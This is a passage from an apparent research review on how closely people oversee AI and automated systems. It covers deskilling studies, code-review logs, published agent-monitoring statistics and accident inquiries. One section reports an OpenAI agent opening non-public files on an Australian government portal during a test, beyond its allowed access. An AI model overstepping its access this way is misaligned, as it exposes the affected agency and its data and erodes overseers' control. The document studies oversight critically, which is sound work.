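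To settle the dispute, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI now or a year later, and have both groups perform some procedures without it throughout. They would compare how much each group's rate of laboratory-confirmed detection changed in the unaided procedures, then withdraw the tool and follow the first weeks closely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 6 percentage points, they would need about 1,700 unaided procedures per group before the first group starts and another 1,700 per group afterwards, or nearly 7,000 in total. They would need more if endoscopists' detection rates drift, and about four times as many to detect a 3-point loss.

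The tool could still be worth using even if it does reduce unaided skill. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 10 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients then do better on average if the tool is on for more than 6/16, or about 38%, of procedures. This assumes that the tool is no more likely to be off in the cases that matter most. But in an emergency, the power cut or unusual conditions that make the decision difficult may also cause the tool to fail.

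### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Both studies followed people who could already perform a colonoscopy, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100. A before-and-after comparison can't detect a skill that someone never learned. To detect that, researchers have to compare people trained with the tool and people trained without it at the same stage of their careers. An organisation can lose its unaided skill without anyone getting worse. Bainbridge raised this concern about plants that relied on former manual operators.

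*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Poland who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, each on at least 500 supervised procedures. In the first 1,000 procedures that each performed without AI, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained group to look more thoroughly.

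The result is encouraging, but it comes from six trainees who were not randomly assigned to a type of training. The large number of patients, 6,000, makes the figures look more precise than they are, because the study compares endoscopists, not patients. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced endoscopists' detection rates before AI ranged from 22% to 46%. If the trainees in Poland varied by a similar amount, two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points by chance.

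Colonoscopy may also be unusually well suited to learning with AI. The trainee still has to steer the camera, look at each alert and decide what it shows, and a laboratory later identifies any polyp they remove. A tool that produces a complete diagnosis or program leaves the learner less to do. Trainees who only approve its output might never practise the reasoning needed to notice its mistakes.

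### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People may not notice how a tool affects their work. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

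The slowdown result is now dated, because the developers used tools from early 2025. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. When people refuse to work without a tool, researchers can't measure how much it helps or how well its users work alone.

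The first trial's finding about self-assessment does not depend on which tools the developers used. If experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, their impressions are weak evidence of its value. A gradual loss of skill would be even harder for them to notice. An endoscopist doing ten unaided procedures a week would find adenomas in an average of about 2.8 patients at the old Polish rate and 2.2 at the new one. Without records, the endoscopist could not tell a difference that small from ordinary weekly variation.

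### From common cases to rare ones

Breast screening is a favourable setting for shared decisions. The developers of MASAI's tool had more than 200,000 examinations for training and testing, and their database included over 10,000 marked cancers. The radiologists read the same kind of image all year, and when they recalled a woman, further tests showed whether she had cancer. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may have helped the radiologists learn to use the tool, since the gain in detection was larger in the whole trial than in the first 80,000 women.

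Decisions about rare disasters provide few past failures to train on and almost no feedback. A trial like MASAI would also be impractical. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in an outcome that affects about 1.8 in 1,000. For a loss that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, a trial with the same precision would need about 18 million decisions.

Dividing the work by risk score also assumes that the AI ranks cases correctly. If a danger is unlike anything the tool has learned from, the tool may give it a low score, and it will then get less scrutiny. There may be a faint hint of this in breast screening, where radiologists with AI support found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, than those without it (31 versus 40). With counts this small, the difference may well be chance, and even a trial of more than 100,000 women was too small to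 settle the question.

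## Records of deployed systems: how closely people review AI output

Few organisations run a trial before deploying an AI tool, but most deployed tools keep a log. A typical log records how many cases were processed, which ones a person approved or changed, and how long each stayed open. Logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, made under real deadlines and with the tool's actual errors.

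A log can't show whether an approval was a judgement. A reviewer who reads a payment request and agrees with the tool leaves the same entry as one who clicks without reading. Override counts have a similar problem. With e, c and f again standing for the tool's error rate, the catch rate and the needless-override rate, the log shows only the total share of answers changed:

ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong 10% of the time, and two reviewers each override 5% of its answers. The first overrides only wrong answers, which corrects half of the errors, so 95% of the final answers are right. The second overrides answers at random, so only 86% are right. Because their override rates are the same, telling the reviewers apart requires knowing which answers were correct.

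Timing is more useful for ruling out a review than for confirming one. Someone who approves 600 lines of code in four seconds can't have read them. But a case that stayed open for an hour may have sat on the screen while the reviewer did something else.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges them. Software companies keep these requests and the reviewers' comments, so they have unusually detailed records of people checking AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study,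 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

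Output per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, though AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold rise to AI, and some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

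Quality does not seem to have collapsed. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base, but also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they were probably just busier.

Quality held, perhaps because the lost reviews had been catching little. About half of all pull requests were approved without comment both before and after the change, and AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Reviewers also commented on more pull requests in total than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. If the shares in the table apply to the same months as these volume figures, the number that got a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that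 no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The other reading is that people reviewed changes less closely and the quality measures were too coarse to show the damage. A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a problem. If defects rise by a third and the share that people notice falls by a quarter, the revert rate stays the same. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or from the company's issue tracker, and they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

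The records show that scrutiny per change fell, but not whether this mattered. Reviewers still scrutinized the AI-written code that reached them. It received about 9% more human comments than similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. This may have been harmless for ordinary changes, but the study can't show whether it was for rare, serious ones. If one change in 50,000 causes a disastrous outage, the whole dataset would contain about four such changes, too few to reveal a doubling of the risk. The company could learn more by having senior engineers carefully re-examine a random sample of approved changes.

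### How often projects skip review

Studies of public code seem to conflict on whether anyone reads what AI agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the typical project, almost all merged code is reviewed, whether people or agents wrote it.

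These results are compatible if a few very active projects merge most of the unread changes. Suppose one project merges 9,000 changes unread, and nine others merge 100 each after reading them all. Then 91% of changes would be merged unread, although the median project read every change. The pooled figure better shows how much unchecked code exists, while the median describes how most maintainers behave.

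*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar effect across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. Some of those may contain AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect, or reviewers with more to read may be giving less attention to everything.

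Maintainers may also skip reviews deliberately. *3100 Opinions* found that, in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, maintainers skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructurings of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. Maintainers seem to save their attention for the changes they think are riskier. This is sensible if they judge the risk correctly, but they get little feedback on their judgment from changes they don't review.

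Comment counts are an unreliable measure of human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, and took this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. The same paper notes that comment counts can also understate human review, since a maintainer may inspect a change carefully and leave no trace.

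### What AI companies publish about supervising agents

AI companies have records of how people supervise agents, but outsiders see only what the companies release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users approve each action by default but can let the agent run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work), while new users did so in 5%.

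Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users did not step in much more often. The interruption rate also overstates how often people correct the agent. Only 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns.

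Even the rise from 5% to 9% is hard to interpret. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the increase may only reflect a change in how people object. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. It estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any checks its customers made later.

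In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own staff in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The best known is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" is the fourth level on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Because the definition assumes supervision, the 26% doesn't measure how closely people supervised. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the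 risk in having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

Other figures in the same release are more informative about oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system checked transcripts afterward and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that about one transcript in every one to two million reached a person this way. The staff who assigned the work may have looked at many more.

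A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what it should have stopped. The blocking rate is a kind of override rate, and interpreting it requires knowing how many harmful actions got through.

More than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to a company figure that Help Net Security reported in September 2026. This figure counts whole tasks and excludes failed ones, including any in which a person intervened too late. Anthropic's figures count turns, actions or shares of work. The same task could count as led by AI under Anthropic's definition and as needing intervention under OpenAI's, so readers can't tell from these figures which company supervises its agents more closely.

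Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers get the main conclusions without much of the evidence behind them.

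### A sepsis alarm that ranked patients poorly

Hospitals can use an AI tool for years without learning how good it is. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that outside researchers validated the model and found an area under the curve of only 0.63, a weakness that routine use had not revealed.

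The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a high AUC doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right.

Suppose a model's risk scores for patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, and a hospital sets the alarm to go off for 20% of patients without sepsis. A model with an AUC of 0.63 then catches about 35% of sepsis cases, while one with an AUC of 0.80 catches about 64%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, the weaker model raises 190 false alarms and misses about 32 cases.

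One doctor would struggle to tell the weaker sepsis model from the better one. In ten sepsis cases, the weaker model would raise three or four alarms and the better one about six, and the doctor would have to remember every case without an alarm. A hospital can easily see the difference by comparing thousands of stored scores with later diagnoses. It could not see the difference in a log of how often staff accepted or dismissed alarms, because the missed patients never triggered one.

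### Overrides by child-welfare screeners and judges

Older studies of public agencies come closer to measuring the quality of overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners see a risk score when deciding whether a report needs investigation. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The researchers could work out the correct scores, so they were able to test how screeners responded to the errors. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

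*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. If a court published only its overall override rate, that figure would not show this difference between judges.

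Courts also see the results of only some overrides. They learn whether a defendant released against the algorithm's advice returns for trial, but not whether a defendant detained against its advice would have returned. A simple tally of overrides that turned out badly would therefore count mistaken releases but miss mistaken detentions, so Angelova and colleagues needed special statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes.

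Some overrides aren't mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges using risk scores at sentencing were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge may think that a young person is less to blame or has more to lose from prison. The score measures only the chance of reoffending, so an analyst who counts this leniency as error has assumed that nothing else should affect the sentence.

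The hotline screeners did better than the nurses in the experiment with misleading predictions, who couldn't reliably tell when to distrust the AI. This may be partly because the screeners faced a different kind of error. The tool had calculated scores from faulty data, and the screeners also had the caller's account and the family's history, which could contradict those scores. If a score is too low because the tool's training data included no similar danger, the screener may not have seen one either, and the file may look normal.

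## Accident investigations and public inquiries

A log may show that someone approved an AI's output, but not what that person knew or whether they had time to object. After a serious accident, investigators can interview the people involved, read their emails and replay recordings, so they can often establish who could have stopped the decision, what information that person had, how long they had to act, and who was accountable for the result.

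### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, puts the crash about 19 minutes into the operator's drive.

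The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot*, a reconstruction published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the system detected the impending collision a little over a second before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, in which time a car at 40 miles per hour travels less than four metres.

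The alert therefore came too late to help, but the operator could also see the road through the windscreen. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, a car at that speed stops in about 50 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in just under three seconds. An operator who noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact could have stopped in time. This operator was looking down towards her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

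Uber's managers had made safety depend more than necessary on the operator's attention. Fortune reports that they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Bainbridge's argument implies that a lone monitor's attention will fade, but the operator also chose to watch a video.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of probation. She only partly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the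 road.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response. Patriot followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so it was automation rather than AI in today's usual sense.

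Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot air-defence system had classified the RAF Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have held fire, but if the classification had been right, waiting could have killed them.

The computer's classification was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and few missiles. Suppose there are 1,000 friendly aircraft for every missile. If the computer classifies every missile correctly but misclassifies one in 1,000 friendly aircraft as a missile, half of its missile warnings are false. It would still score 99.9% on a test that counted correct classifications.

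The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war hit friendly forces, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles. Patriot can have both a low error rate per aircraft and a high error rate per engagement. The rate per engagement is more useful to a crew deciding whether to fire.

According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that Patriot could not combine its own radar data with information from other sensors. To fill a greater role effectively, troops would have needed that information and practice tracking aircraft. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews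 had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

The board publicly criticized equipment, training and procedures rather than individual soldiers. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

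### Robodebt: a wrong formula and four years to notice

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme relied on income averaging, which divides a person's annual income evenly across the year, and involved no machine learning.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. For example, someone might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and then claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging over the year assigns them A$750 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. The scheme could then conclude that they had failed to report income and demand money back.

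IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission named the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm. A caseworker with the person's payslips could have spotted the mistake, but one who saw only the averaged figure would have had no reason to reject it. The people who received the debt notices knew their own work history, but they might have needed records that were several years old, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

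The senior officials and ministers responsible for Robodebt had far more time to decide than a Patriot crew. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept relying on income averaging until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous cases during those years. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government continued to use the formula for others.

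The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was roughly A$4,000 per person. No single debt looked like a disaster, but everyone whose income varied was exposed to the same error. The commission referred some of the people involved for possible civil or criminal action, but The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that it put their names in a sealed chapter.

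### nH Predict: allegations that no court has decided

A lawsuit over insurance in the United States raises a similar concern about many small decisions, but it has not yet produced a finding. In 2023, families of patients with private Medicare plans sued UnitedHealth, a large health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

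The plaintiffs say the tool produced an estimate, an employee used it to set the date the patient's care would end, and a medical director signed the denial. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimate, and later within 1%. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who thought someone needed 25 days would have had to miss the target to approve them. If it applied to an average, the employee could have extended one patient's stay only by shortening others. Either way, the target would measure agreement with the tool instead of the quality of the decision.

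UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. This distinction matters less if employees had to match the tool's estimate, but whether they had to is disputed.

The complaint also alleges that patients who appealed denials won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If 0.2% of denials led to appeals, patients would have appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won more than 180. Those results don't establish how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%. It could still be high if many people with strong cases were too ill to appeal.

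In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of the tool, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. The judge considered the documents relevant, but the order does not establish that the company designed the tool for that purpose. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses, so the central claims were still untested.

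### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The company says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct who learned of the incident and when.

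| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
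| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The published accounts don't mention anyone watching the agent as it worked. During the test, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The people who set up the test could have decided otherwise, but their chance to prevent the breach came before the agent started.

OpenAI found the breach while searching records of past runs for unintended behaviour. Services Australia hadn't noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

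OpenAI said it took four weeks to report the incident after recording it because it was validating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later said the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. A company that reports early risks embarrassment if it is mistaken, but if it waits, the agency bears most of the risk because others could exploit the same weakness in the meantime. Similarly, a reviewer who bears little of the loss from an error has little reason to check.

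The email went to a mailbox where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia then rated the incident as low impact, partly because it had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal data. That lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the agency could detect such access, and its systems had missed the original breach.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised and that a government taskforce is investigating whether the company broke the law. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the agent.

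### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but has not published its report. An October Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, cited officials who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. Bloomberg reported that the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. These findings come from unnamed officials, so they are weaker evidence than a published report.

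The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the military's main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Military staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

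Planners used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps propose targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Those staff and Palantir could therefore each have thought that checking the intelligence was the other's job.

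Suppose 2% of the entries in a target database are out of date, and a tool flags half of those and none of the others. An entry the tool doesn't flag then has about a 1% chance of being out of date, down from 2%. If the tool doesn't check for outdated entries, the chance stays at 2%. A planner who doesn't know whether the tool makes this check can't tell how much reassurance to take from the absence of a flag.

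The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners can prepare targets in advance and work on many at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets. There were also fewer specialists to object. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, then refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign.

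People disagree about whether to blame AI for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said the fault was human. Lawfare argues that the problem was a flawed targeting process, whether or not it included AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing reported so far shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

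These accounts are compatible with the reported finding of over-reliance, because over-reliance is human behavior. An up-to-date database would probably have prevented the strike. A planner who checked the images or a tool that flagged the discrepancy might also have prevented it. It is not known whether the planners would have caught the error without Maven. They might have looked more carefully, or used the same database and made the same mistake.

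Nobody has publicly answered for the strike. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, but its report isn't binding. The military may sometimes lack the records an inquiry would need. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Central Command says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI-assisted targeting in another strike, which killed a student by mistake.

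### Warnings that did not reach the right person

In most of these cases, there was a warning before the harm occurred or while it was still growing, but the person who could have acted on it either did not receive it in time or did not act.

| Case | Existing warning | Who needed to act | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The car was tracking something in its path | The operator | The car alerted her 5.4 seconds after first detecting Herzberg |
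| Patriot | The military knew of identification problems | Commanders | Nobody fixed the problem before the war |
| Robodebt | A tribunal had rejected income averaging | Officials and ministers | They continued for years |
| Minab | An analyst had noticed that the site had changed | Target planners | It never reached the target database |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI had recorded the breach | Services Australia | OpenAI passed it on four weeks later |

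More time would have helped the operator in Tempe and the Patriot crews, but it did not help the officials in charge of Robodebt, who had years and plenty of warnings. The commission criticised public servants for the lengths they went to to please ministers who wanted savings. If the reports of targets in the nH Predict case are accurate, employees there were under similar pressure to agree with the tool. The Patriot crews faced a milder form of this pressure. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained them to trust a largely automatic system, according to MIT Technology Review.

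Requiring a named person to approve each decision solves only part of this problem. Amazon's reported requirement that senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted code makes clear who is responsible for a change. A similar rule would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber already had a named person in the driver's seat. Engineers who sign off on code also need enough time to read it, and must be able to reject it without being penalised for delay.

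### Inquiries study disasters

Governments rarely hold an inquiry into a decision that turned out well. This makes it hard to tell whether the failures that investigators find raise the risk of a bad outcome or are common whatever the outcome.

The inquiries report how often reviewers were in a hurry before a disaster, but not how often they are in a hurry across all decisions. Suppose reviewers were in a hurry in 80% of disasters. If they are in a hurry for 80% of all decisions, the finding gives no reason to think that hurrying makes disasters more likely. If they are in a hurry for only 20% of all decisions, a hurried decision is 16 times as likely to end in disaster as an unhurried one.

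The same gap affects judgements about human oversight. When a planner notices that a target is a school and removes it from the list, there are no deaths to investigate. An inquiry into one strike can't show how often this happens. If thousands of planners have done it, the human check works far better than Minab suggests, but if almost none have, Minab may be typical of what happens when the database is wrong.

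OpenAI's search of its past runs was unusual because it covered runs that nobody had complained about. Information Age reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unintended behaviour by its agents. Some of those organisations might otherwise never have known. A military command or an insurer could similarly examine a random sample of its uneventful decisions and record how long each reviewer had, what they saw, and whether they had noticed any errors.

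## Catastrophic decisions: simulated crises and structural arguments

Nuclear warnings, severe pandemics and decisions to halt a dangerous AI system are too rare to compare cases in which leaders had AI advice with cases in which they did not. Researchers therefore study simulated crises or argue from how institutions behave. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. Participants in a simulation know that nobody will die, and an argument may fail if one of its premises is false.

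Machines already play a part in some of these decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes automation in nuclear early warning, targeting and launch control, with people often still deciding whether to launch.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more or less in a military task. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the plane clearly. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer.

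The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. That gave eight conditions, plus a ninth with no suggestion.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most. They changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

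These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance rather than automation bias. Relying on the advice may also have been sensible, since participants got 53% of the practice planes right on average, and someone who does barely better than guessing loses little by taking advice. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is the least certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

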